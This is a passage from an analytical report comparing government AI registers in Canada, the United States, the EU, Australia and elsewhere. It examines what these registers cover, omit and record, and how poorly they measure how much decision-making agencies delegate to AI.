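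The 409 systems belonged to 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI, and some may not have reported theirs. Most entries came from a small group that included the employment department, which administers benefits, the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Canada School of Public Service, which trains civil servants. None of the last three mainly decides individual cases, so the number of entries per body would be a better measure of where staff experiment with AI than of where AI affects citizens.

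About 39% of the systems (160) were in production and 44% (180) were still in development. The register's total of more than 400 systems is over twice the number in production. If all 180 systems in development went live, the number in production would rise to 340 with no new entries in the register, so the total would stay the same.

Das and colleagues also found more development and deployment since 2022. This may reflect a real increase, but a first register tends to exaggerate such trends. Departments listed what they had in 2025, and many systems from 2017 or 2018 had probably disappeared by then. Growth would be easier to measure if a later edition kept retired systems, as the Dutch register does.

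#### "Internal" systems that affect the public

Federal employees were the main users in 86% of entries. Das and colleagues summarise this as systems "deployed internally for efficiency", which is easy to misread. The field records only who uses a system, so the 86% can include systems that help federal employees make decisions about the public, such as border officers or staff who decide applications for employment insurance.

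The border agency's Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 compares names across datasets, ranks the matches and flags travellers and goods that it rates as high-risk. It draws on 28 personal information banks, more than any other system in the register. Officers use the system, and the travellers it flags may face extra questions or a search. The entry gives almost no detail about how officers review a flag. A flag may be only advisory, or it may trigger a mandatory check, in which case the software in effect decides whom officers stop.

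Other systems for staff contribute to decisions about the public. One highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. Another scores the risk of low-value courier packages. A third looks for employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If officers skip the cases this last system finds, the system has in effect decided them, although no claimant would receive a decision to appeal.

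Many entries describe ordinary office tools, such as those for translation, programming and transcribing audio. Another is CANChat, a chatbot that the broadcasting regulator built and several other departments have adopted or adapted. If each department registers its own version, one product will appear several times, as civil affairs software does in the Dutch register. Das and colleagues distinguish systems that inform staff, predict outcomes, recommend actions and automate routine tasks, but they do not count the entries in each group. Those counts would have been more useful for measuring delegation than the 86% figure.

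#### What the entries leave out

Das and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic silences" for information that the register systematically omits. They found that entries often mentioned speed, accuracy or a reduced workload, but seldom explained how departments train staff to interpret a result or recognise a mistake. Some entries described a system as a pilot with uncertain results. Others presented systems as reliable at difficult tasks, such as checking identity documents, and many did not mention uncertainty.

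The entry for software that automates issuing social insurance numbers contains the phrase "when certain criteria are met". Das and colleagues object that the phrase plays down how often document checks can go wrong. Readers also cannot judge how much the state has delegated to the software, because they cannot tell what the criteria are, what share of applications meets them, or whether an employee looks at those applications.

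They argue more broadly that a register influences what officials and citizens regard as AI that needs oversight. If entries describe technical functions and time savings, AI looks like dependable equipment and its effects on people's cases become harder to question. They conclude that such registers could turn accountability into a compliance exercise.

The evidence that the register omits information is stronger than the evidence that it has changed how officials or citizens think. Anyone can check that the listed fields do not cover overrides or training, but the study did not interview officials or citizens. A simpler explanation for the omissions is that a list for preventing duplicate purchases needs to include what a product does and who supplies it. A department that wanted to borrow CANChat would not expect to find a discussion of discretion there. This doesn't make the register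 a better accountability tool, but it suggests that a few extra fields might fix part of the problem.

The method also makes the size of the problem hard to judge. Das and colleagues treated both what entries emphasised and what they left out as meaningful, but did not report how many of the 409 entries failed to mention human review. Some did mention it, including the entry for the border agency's security screening software, which makes clear that people take the final decisions. Counting such statements would have shown whether the omission affected half of the decision-making systems or nearly all of them.

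The register's supplier figures are relevant to dependency, which Wuttke and colleagues identified as one of the dangers of delegation. Departments had developed 43% of the systems themselves and obtained 38% from outside vendors. Microsoft alone supplied 46. Das and colleagues see this as a challenge to Canada's ambition for "sovereign AI". The supplier field is useful because it shows how many offices rely on the same company, but it does not show whether any of them could still do the work without it.

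### Comparing the three lists

The register, the published assessments and the Tracking Automated Government list each cover a different set of systems.

| List | Who compiles it | What it covers | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI register | Federal government | AI for any purpose, including systems in development | 409 systems |
| Impact assessments | Each department | Systems that make or support administrative decisions, with or without AI | About 12 of the 303 tools on the independent list |
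| Tracking Automated Government | Starling Centre | Automated tools that outsiders have identified | 303 tools |

The register lists more systems than the independent list does, but it omits Chinook, which outsiders know about, unless Chinook appears under another name. A register entry without an assessment doesn't prove that a department broke the rules, because the directive doesn't require an assessment for a translation tool, a system still in an early test, or anything at the Canada Revenue Agency. The register nevertheless includes an agency system that searches billions of historical records and access logs for fraudulent transactions.

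Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the register's entries and took this as a sign of a gap between the directive and practice. They are probably right, but the size of the gap depends on how many of the roughly 160 systems in production make or support administrative decisions. Researchers could measure the gap by reading those entries, setting aside the office tools and searching the portal for assessments of the rest. SSAName3 would be a good place to start because it flags individuals, though national security or the system's age might explain a missing assessment.

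Carefully matching the entries on two of the lists could also give an estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose that the independent list contains 120 federal AI systems in production and that 60 of them are among the register's 160 (the 120 and the 60 are invented). The register then covers half of the systems on the independent list. If it also covers half of all such systems, the total is about 320, of which 220 appear on at least one list and 100 on neither.

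The estimate assumes that a system's presence on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other. That is doubtful here, since both officials and researchers can easily find a large, well-known system. The overlap would then be too high and the estimate of 100 missing systems too low. The estimate could instead be too high if departments avoided registering the tools that campaigners criticise most. An analyst could look for both problems by repeating the calculation for separate areas, such as immigration and benefits, and checking whether coverage was lower where decisions were more sensitive.

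## The US federal inventory of AI uses

US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year. President Trump ordered the first inventory in December 2020, and Congress made the requirement law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Each year has its own edition, so an analyst can compare one year's list with the next, which is harder with a register that offices overwrite.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, tells agencies what to report. The Biden administration expanded the reporting rules after what FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* calls a rocky first couple of years for the inventory. In April 2025, OMB's director replaced those rules with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought,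 2025), which tells agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps the yearly inventory.

### What agencies must list

Each record describes a "use case", a specific situation in which an agency uses AI. Agencies must list uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired, whether they built the software or bought it. Unlike the British standard, the inventory does not require a use to affect the public, so it includes research tools and office software as well as systems that help decide benefit claims.

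The main omissions are the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also excludes national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may withhold a use from the public if freedom of information law allows it, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the inventory also doesn't account for AI deployed inside agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

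Vought's definition of AI excludes robotic process automation, which repeats clerical steps such as copying data between systems, and software that only follows rules written by people. The US inventory would therefore omit a simple income-limit rule even if it were used to decide a million claims a year, whereas the Dutch register could include it.

For 2025, OMB let agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and sorting email, so an agency can report such a use once even if many offices rely on it. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency's inventory might show all its employees' drafting with chatbots as a single line. This is still more than the British register shows, since departments there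 don't have to report ad hoc use of office assistants.

Some entries describe uses that come close to policymaking. FedScoop found two tools at the Administration for Children and Families that look for job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Officials who read the grants themselves might interpret an order narrowly in one office and broadly in another, whereas a tool could apply one interpretation everywhere. Whoever configured the tool would then have more influence over what the order meant in practice.

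### The yearly totals

The 2024 edition has two totals because several agencies submitted their lists late.

| Edition | Uses | Agencies listing uses | Uses flagged for their effect on rights or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | – |
| 2024, in mid-December | 1,757 | 37 | 227 |
| 2024, with late submissions | About 2,130 | – | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 |

The December figures come from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). The other figures come from Brookings, though the later 2024 total is inferred from its percentages. For 2025, Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the same number of uses as Brookings but counts 56 submitting agencies. The other 15 may have reported that they had no uses to list, since agencies without AI must also notify OMB.

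The late submissions affect the growth rate. Government Executive reported a 105% increase in 2025 because it started from the December total of 1,757. Brookings started from the fuller total and found a 69% increase. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared the 29 agencies that had posted their lists by early February and found 2,987 uses, up 77% from 1,684.

They also affect the apparent level of risk. Between the two 2024 totals, the inventory gained about 370 uses and 124 flags. Unless agencies relabelled some uses, about a third of the late ones had a flag, compared with 13% of those in the December list. The Justice Department, which uses AI in investigations and prisons, was one of the agencies missing in December. An analyst using the December list would have underestimated both the number of uses and the share that could harm someone.

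Changes in what agencies report distort the series even more. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed in any major way, and that the new list included research and development NASA had not reported before. Without NASA, the government-wide increase falls from 69% to about 51%.

The Energy Department may be a similar case. It attributed the growth of its inventory in 2023 to a clarification of what counted as research. The total then fell in 2024 and rose 330% in 2025, to 340 uses. Excluding both agencies, the overall increase is about 40%, and that figure still includes nine agencies that reported for the first time.

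OMB asks agencies for the date when a use became operational or its pilot began. Analysts could use these dates to assign NASA's newly listed uses to the years they started, as they could with complete Dutch records. This wouldn't work for uses still in development, which have no such date.

The categories also changed slightly between 2024 and 2025. The most common type of use in 2024 was "mission-enabling", meaning internal support. In 2025 it was science, largely because of NASA. Comparing only the top categories could give the misleading impression that the government had turned from administration to science in a year.

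### Following uses from one edition to the next

A permanent number for each use would let analysts track it from one edition to the next even if its name changed. OMB requires such numbers and forbids agencies to reuse them, but lets agencies delete them from the public version. In 2025, the Departments of Health and Human Services, Education, and State were among the agencies that published no identification numbers.

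Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, therefore matched uses by agency and name, and found more than 1,000 that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. About 207 of them had been flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. In 2025, agencies labelled 175 of these "high-impact", the term that replaced the earlier flags, and moved the other 32 to a lower category. They also moved eight uses from a lower category to "high-impact", including some in medical billing and diagnosis.

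Another 144 uses flagged in 2024 have no match in the 2025 edition, because agencies dropped or renamed them. Of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 edition, 262 have no match in 2024. Some are new and some probably have new names, so the rise from 351 to 445 doesn't show that agencies added 94 systems.

The FBI uses machine learning to help its field offices decide which reported threats to deal with first. The Justice Department flagged this use in 2024 but did not label it high-impact in 2025. Agencies explained more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, the test OMB introduced in 2025. The FBI might still rely on the software as much as before.

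The Justice Department also uses PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend and that has helped determine who is eligible for early release. Two of the department's offices list what appears to be the same tool in the 2025 edition, but only one labels it high-impact. PATTERN therefore counts twice in the total number of uses and once in the number of high-impact uses.

The unit varies in other ways too. Some agencies listed programming languages such as R as separate uses, occasionally more than once, while others didn't list them. The rules for retired uses are better, because an agency must list each one in one more edition before removing it, so readers can tell that it has ended. Around 9% of the 2025 entries were retired uses.

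### High-impact AI

Vought defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The label can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision. If caseworkers nearly always follow a score when deciding housing benefit claims, the scoring tool should count as high-impact even though a caseworker signs every decision letter.

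This comes closer to defining delegation than the Dutch risk categories or Canada's impact levels do, because it depends on how much weight the output carries. Like the "draws strongly" test in the SCHUFA judgment, it has no numerical threshold.

The high-impact category still covers more than decisions about people. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in any of 15 areas. These include benefit claims, immigration risk assessments and the identification of criminal suspects, but also traffic control, medical devices and robots that could injure someone. An analyst studying administrative delegation would first have to exclude physical systems such as robots.

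#### Disagreement about "principal basis"

If an agency decides that a use in one of the 15 areas doesn't meet the definition, an official must explain why in writing. Agencies did this for 110 uses in the 2025 edition. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many of them argued that the output was not the principal basis for a decision, and she called the definition "extremely narrow".

Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security applied the "high-impact" label differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses "not high-impact" when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled its uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for a decision. If both agencies used the same software in the same way, only Customs and Border Protection's use would be counted as high-impact.

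Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, also criticised the test in FedScoop. She argued that when software and people reach a decision together, it is hard to tell whether the software's output is a principal basis for it, and much easier to tell whether AI is involved at all. Her test would probably produce more consistent labels, and it makes sense for deciding which systems need safeguards. It would be less useful for measuring delegation, because it would group a tool that settles almost every case with one that officials glance at and ignore. The 2024 test, whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, fell somewhere between hers and the principal-basis test.

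Agencies also have a reason to avoid the high-impact label. A high-impact use needs testing before deployment, an impact assessment, an independent review, monitoring, staff training and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to put these safeguards in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI. Around that date, several agencies changed their inventories, and some removed the label from certain uses. They may have been correcting mistakes. Either way, a drop in the number of high-impact uses around the deadline is weak evidence that officials have taken decisions back from software.

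#### Numbers, waivers and accuracy

The 445 high-impact uses make up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs has the most, followed by the justice, homeland security and energy departments. The health department has the largest inventory but labels very few of its uses high-impact. NASA first identified three possible high-impact uses, decided they didn't qualify, and now has one.

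An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and had to publish summaries on their websites by 3 April 2026. OMB does not appear to have published the total number of waivers.

In 2024, OMB extended the deadline for complying with that year's rules by up to a year for 206 of the 227 flagged uses in the December list, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Agencies most often needed the time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks. Unlike a waiver, which removes a safeguard, an extension only delays it. Nine in ten of the flagged uses were therefore running or being developed without all of the required protections when the rules took effect.

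The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed earlier inventories from 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Agencies still leave out information. Wirtschafter found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. She counted a safeguard as missing if the agency had marked it "in process" but was already using the AI.

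An unofficial tally, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, found only 16 uses with a stated appeal process. People may still be able to appeal in the other cases, since an agency may have left the field blank or may rely on its ordinary appeals process.

Wirtschafter's comparison shows that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently, but it doesn't show which labels are right. To find out whether PATTERN is a principal basis for early-release decisions, an auditor would have to compare its scores with what prison officials decided.

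### The broadest schema, half filled in

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the American inventory with registers elsewhere. The American inventory had the broadest schema, with 21 of the 23 kinds of information compared, and was the only one with a field for appeals. But on average, agencies had filled in a field for 54.9% of records, the lowest rate among the countries compared.

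Some of that gap may be by design, because OMB asks about testing, appeals and other safeguards only for high-impact uses in operation, which make up at most 12% of the inventory. If Das and Guha measured those fields against all 3,611 records, the average would be low even if every agency had followed the rules. They write that they counted only "eligible" records, but don't say whether this excludes uses that were exempt from a question. Wirtschafter's figure of 85% is better evidence of non-compliance because it covers only uses for which agencies had to answer.

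Das and Guha also found that 44.6% of the listed uses were still in development. Brookings reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage are either in development or being piloted. Agencies have retired another 9%, which leaves somewhat under a third of the inventory, or around 1,100 of 3,600 uses, in full operation.

The records are also concentrated in a few agencies. Das and Guha calculate that five organisations supplied 58.2% of them and NASA alone supplied 14.6%. Brookings gives a lower figure for the top five, 52.5%, and FedScoop ranks NASA second, behind the health department. NASA's 14.6% would be about 527 records, roughly 100 more than FedScoop counted. The sources may differ because they grouped agencies differently or used different versions of the file.

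The inventory is a poor guide to where the government makes decisions about people. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, listed about 33 uses, 17 of which supported services and benefit claims. NASA listed nearly 13 times as many, mostly in research.

Nobody could calculate the share of decisions delegated to AI from the 2025 inventory, even if agencies completed every field. The schema has no field for how many cases a system handles, how often officials override it, or whether a person reviews each result. Agencies describe the system's outputs in their own words, so an analyst might learn that a tool produces a risk score but not how many people it scored. The inventory would be more useful for identifying which offices to question, since the 445 high-impact uses, minus those not yet in operation, are few enough for OMB or GAO to ask each agency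 for its number of decisions and overrides.

### Counting hours instead of uses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government, has a target measured in work hours. In its playbook, GSA describes its "Million Hour Challenge" as an effort to "shift one million hours from low to high-value work" during the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years, which together run from October 2025 to September 2027. Some reports, including the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, describe the target more dramatically, as a plan to automate a million work hours a year.

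GSA counts hours toward the target whether it saves them by automating work, eliminating unnecessary requirements or simplifying processes. It had already saved more than 125,000 hours by improving processes and removed more than 115,000 hours of annual workload by dropping requirements, which eliminates work rather than transferring it to a machine.

The progress figures mix these methods too. GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said in April that the agency had "identified" about 400,000 hours (Washington Technology, *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts*, 2026). By June, he was crediting automation with freeing about 400,000 hours, and staff had reported processes that accounted for another 500,000 (FedManager, *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours*). At least some of the 900,000 hours may therefore be savings that GSA expects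 but has not yet made. Coghill (2026), writing for a training company, notes that GSA describes its estimates as unaudited.

Even so, hours measure how much work the software replaces, which a count of uses does not. A tool that saves one employee ten minutes a week and a tool that replaces a department's data entry each count as one use, though the second saves far more hours. A million hours is about 480 years of work at 40 hours a week. GSA's target also covers the automation of repetitive, rules-based work, which OMB leaves out of the inventory when the software contains no AI.

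The hours officials spend on decisions can also show a loss of human involvement. Suppose officials make 10,000 benefit decisions a year and spend 30 minutes on each, or 5,000 hours in total. Their office then buys software that recommends a result, and they spend three minutes approving each recommendation, or 500 hours in total. The inventory lists one more use and an official still makes every decision, but officials spend 90% less time on the decisions. Three minutes may be too little to read a file and reach a different result.

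The same 4,500 hours could also come from software that finds the right documents and leaves the whole judgement to the official, in which case the office would have delegated only the search. Hours saved are a measure of labour, so they give a large weight to tedious work and almost none to a quick decision with serious consequences. If software alone now refuses a claim that an official used to refuse in two minutes, the office saves only two minutes, however much the claimant loses.

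## What the registers have in common and where they differ

An American "use case", a British "tool" and a Dutch "algorithm" are different units, so the length of a register is a poor basis for ranking governments. The registers' fields are easier to compare. Das and Guha searched country by country for national and international registers between 26 June and 11 July 2026 and compared the fields in those they found. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and left out registers for a single city or agency.

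Such lists are still unusual. Das and Guha cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in which 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area. But only three had a mandatory list of those uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

### The fields that registers share

Das and Guha report 17 registers but seem to have analysed 16. They found 17 national lists, excluded those of Australia, China and India because they could not obtain the data, and added two international collections.

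Matching the registers' fields by meaning instead of by name gives 23 kinds of information. For example, a question about whether staff can intervene and one about whether a person takes the final decision both count as "human involvement". This makes the registers comparable, but it hides a difference that matters for measuring delegation, because software may settle a case alone even when an official could have intervened.

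Every register names the system and the body responsible for it. Fifteen give the type of technology, and 14 give a description and the system's stage, such as pilot or in operation. Fields that would help someone challenge a system are rare. Das and Guha found that only the Dutch and American registers have a field for risks, only the French and Dutch have one for the legal basis, and only the French and American have one for outside evaluation.

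Das and Guha found that only the American inventory has a field for appeals. This is hard to reconcile with the British records, because the Department for Work and Pensions' records include entries on both appeals and risks. Das and Guha may have used the short online listing of each tool instead of the full record, which would also explain why they found the British records almost 100% complete. Fields on accountability are probably a little more common than their count suggests.

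Das and Guha measured how similar two registers are by dividing the number of fields that both have by the number that at least one has. The average across all pairs was 0.53. Two registers with 13 fields each would score 0.53 if they had nine in common (9 divided by 17). Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with Chile and Colombia the most alike. Pairs of registers started within two years of each other scored only slightly higher than other pairs (0.540 compared with 0.504), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Das and Guha therefore found no sign that governments are settling on a common format.

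Registers with few fields tend to be the most complete. Argentina's register covers five of the 23 kinds of information and Singapore's covers eight, and both are 100% complete. A completion rate on its own therefore favours governments that ask their offices for little information.

The registers also cover different stages of development and use. The American inventory has 3,611 records and the Dutch register has 1,507, but the Dutch register has more records of systems in operation. It has about 1,370, or 91% of its total, compared with about 1,100 in the American inventory, calculated from Brookings' percentages. In Colombia, 65.5% of the records describe systems still in development. Singapore's list is a catalogue of technology on offer, and almost half of it comes from one university.

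### Two lists of the same country

Some countries have their own register and are also covered by an international collection, so Das and Guha could check whether the two listed the same systems. They found 490 possible pairs by comparing titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions. They then checked each pair by hand and accepted 81 as matches, leaving out any that were ambiguous. Most of the matches involved Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU collection of examples of technology in government.

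| Country | Records in the national register | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Records in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |

This overlap is a poor basis for estimating the number of missing systems, probably because the lists cover different things. The calculation one might use for the two Canadian lists gives about 240 systems in Norway, 3,000 in the UK and 28,000 in the Netherlands, but the Dutch government is unlikely to have more than a hundred times as many systems as the Norwegian one. Das and Guha used only those Tech Watch records in which AI was the main technology, while the Dutch register includes simple algorithms. Pilots make up 41% of the Tech Watch records but at most 9% of the Dutch ones.

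Some matches are probably missing too, because the same system can have a different name in each list. Das and Guha had no complete list against which to check how many they had missed. The compilers of one Norwegian list may have copied from the other, so Norway's high overlap is not proof of good coverage.

### Where information gets lost

Das and Guha conclude that registers are not censuses of government AI. They describe four layers: institutional scope is which bodies and systems the register includes, schema affordances are what its fields allow an office to report, and reporting realisation is whether offices fill in those fields. These three produce the fourth, public representation, which is the picture of government AI that readers get.

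The framework is useful because it separates problems that look the same to a reader but need different fixes. Suppose readers cannot find out from a register how many claims a housing-benefit office scores for fraud. If the office is exempt, the government would have to change the scope rule. If the register has no field for the number of claims, it needs one. If the field is blank, somebody has to press the office for an answer.

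It does not cover information that nobody has collected, such as the error rate of Avola, the Dutch program that recommends welfare decisions.

Das and Guha propose a small common core of fields rather than a single template for every government. The core would include, for example, an identification number, the responsible organisation, the system's stage and the date of the last update. Governments could add modules on subjects such as human involvement, risk and appeals. For measuring delegation, a start date would be better than the date of the last update, which bulk edits can change.

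### The five registers side by side

For measuring delegation, the differences between the five registers matter more than the fields they share.

| Register | Unit listed | Who must report | Simple rule-based software | Human involvement | Number of decisions | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki (2020 design) | AI system | Nobody | Unclear | Free text | No field | Amsterdam removed entries without explanation |
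| Netherlands | Algorithm or group of algorithms | No legal duty, but ministries agreed to publish some categories | Included | Free text | No field | Status and start date; retired systems stay listed |
| United Kingdom | Tool | Central departments, and arm's-length bodies that deal with the public | Only if the algorithm is "complex" | Free text | Field exists, but offices use different units | Phase; offices must update the record when a tool retires |
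| Canada (AI register) | AI system | Federal bodies; 42 have entries | Only if it counts as AI | No field | No field | Status and date |
| United States | Use of AI | Most federal agencies, by law | Excluded | No field for whether a person reviews each result | No field | Yearly editions; agencies may omit identification numbers |

None of the five registers has a field for the override rate. Only the British template asks for the number of decisions. The Canadian impact assessments, which are separate from the register, contain more precise questions than any of the five about how a system assists or replaces human judgement. An analyst would have to combine parts of several designs to get the information needed for one delegation share.

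Whether a register includes simple rules could reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose a Dutch and an American agency both apply an automatic income limit, which the Dutch register could list but the American inventory could not. If the American agency then replaced its rule with a machine-learning model that only advised officials, its number of listed uses would rise even though officials were making the decisions again.

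Peljto and colleagues compared the Dutch template with the more detailed standard of the Eurocities network. The Eurocities standard has separate required fields for training data and for the data a system uses in operation, whereas the Dutch template has one general field for data. The Eurocities standard also distinguishes seven stages in a system's life, from planned to retired, and requires cities to describe how they monitor performance, how staff can intervene and how people can object.

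The register's most useful field for measuring delegation is the type of use, which can be descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive. A descriptive system reports what has happened, while a prescriptive one recommends what to do. These types roughly match the steps from sorting to recommending, but readers can't tell from them how often officials follow the recommendations. Participation is voluntary, and cities answer in free text.

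### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will create a common set of fields for all member states. Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up a database of high-risk AI systems, Article 49 determines who must register, and Annex VIII lists what they must enter. Many high-risk uses involve decisions the state might delegate to AI, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits.

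The supplier of a high-risk system must register it before selling it or putting it into service. A public authority must then register its own use and link it to the supplier's entry. If sixty towns bought the same high-risk product, the database would show one system with sixty users, which would solve the Dutch register's problem of listing the same product repeatedly.

Under Annex VIII, suppliers must enter their identity and the system's name, purpose, way of working, status and certificates. Public authorities add summaries of their assessments of fundamental rights and data protection. Nobody has to enter the number of decisions, the override rate or the time officials spend on a case. The common fields would therefore make it easier to count systems and their users across Europe, but not to measure how much those users delegate.

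Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. This section will cover some of the decisions with the most serious consequences for individuals, though there may be good reasons to hide how a police model works. Publishing the number of hidden entries would at least show how much is missing, as it would for the Dutch and British exemptions.

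The Act's definition of AI also leaves gaps. Peljto and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 classify expert systems as AI but list logistic regression, a common statistical method for calculating risk scores, as an example of a method that is not AI. A fraud score calculated with logistic regression could therefore stay out of the database, while a model like Smart Check would fall within the definition. Readers could not learn from this difference how closely officials follow either score.

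#### What the Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, including those in public services, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. It doesn't mention the part that contains Article 49, so the duty to register appears to have kept its earlier date. This probably makes little difference, because suppliers can hardly register high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply. The database was not publicly available when Peljto and colleagues looked for it in February 2026.

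Systems already in use when the rules start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits model that a ministry installed in 2026 might therefore not appear in the database until 2030. The number of entries could jump that year even if no ministry had bought anything new, much as the Dutch register grew before its deadline.

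The Omnibus also shortened the form for systems that the supplier considers harmless despite their use in a high-risk area. Article 6(3) allows a supplier to conclude this if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that suppliers must still register these systems, but no longer have to summarise their reasons for considering them harmless or list the countries where they are available.

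That summary would have been one of the most useful parts of the database for studying delegation, because suppliers would have had to explain why their software did not materially influence decisions. Suppliers must still name the condition in Article 6(3) they rely on, and national authorities can request the full assessment. But outsiders can no longer check the reasoning, and without the list of countries it will be harder to tell where these tools are used.

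### Australia's statements

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement. Each agency writes one statement about all its AI and does not have to list individual uses. The rule excludes defence and intelligence bodies. Corporate bodies, which are legally separate from the government, are encouraged but not required to publish a statement.

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether agencies were complying. In August 2025 they searched for statements as a technically skilled member of the public might, then checked the websites of 198 government entities. After comparing their results with a list from the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, they had 110 statements. They found none for 30 other bodies that may have been in scope, including the agency that runs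 Australia's disability insurance scheme.

The Digital Transformation Agency considered 92 bodies bound by the policy and all of them compliant. If the 30 others also had to publish, about three-quarters would be compliant. The ADM+S Centre, the researchers' own institute, writes in its release *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that the government regarded the 30 as out of scope. Johnson (2026) writes in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* that the government regarded only some of them as out of scope.

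The government's view is plausible for several of the 30, since the Reserve Bank and the disability agency are corporate bodies. However, its list was not entirely reliable, as it credited a statement to the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had stopped operating in 2014 and for which Weatherall and colleagues could find neither a statement nor a website. By March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) reported that all 94 bodies subject to the rule had published statements, along with 20 volunteers, and it had put links to them in one place. Even so, if the disability agency uses AI to help assess claims, that use could be missing from the statements without anyone having broken the rule.

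#### What agencies wrote

The statements were often vague. Fourteen agencies wrote that they used no AI, and the researchers could not tell whether five others did. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that used AI. The Australian Federal Police described its use as "exploring opportunities to enrich data". Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who might commit a crime.

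Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the government's instructions. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it did not use AI in ways that the public might directly interact with, or be significantly affected by, without human intervention. This could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that its effects are small, or that its effects are large but an official is involved. IP Australia, the patent and trade mark office, gave a better answer, describing a fully automated tool for checking trade marks.

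Weatherall and colleagues recommended asking separately whether the public interacts with AI, whether AI significantly affects the public, and whether any decisions happen without human intervention. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* now separates the first two questions, but its list of required information no longer mentions human review. Separating the questions may make the answers clearer, but omitting human review may make them less informative about delegation.

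More detailed information will exist inside the government. Since December 2025, the policy has required agencies to keep a register of uses that fall within its scope, name someone responsible for each and assess the impact every year. Agencies can choose whether to publish these registers. An auditor could use them to find out what the public statements leave out.

#### Tracking changes in the wording

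Researchers at the Australian National University have added a record of changes over time. According to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, a program has saved every statement daily since 11 November 2025 and noted any differences. By June 2026 the program had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements.

The tracker provides a better history than most registers, but it records changes in wording, not in how agencies use AI. The Museum of Australian Democracy has revised its statement most often, with 31 changes, according to ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. The museum's use of AI is unlikely to have changed more than that of every large department. The tracker would be more useful for finding when an agency first mentioned a particular tool or stopped mentioning human review.

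### Germany's two platforms

Germany has no federal register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two closest substitutes. Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, "marketplace of AI possibilities") lists systems in public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme promotes AI research and business, and most of its 1,305 projects are not government systems.

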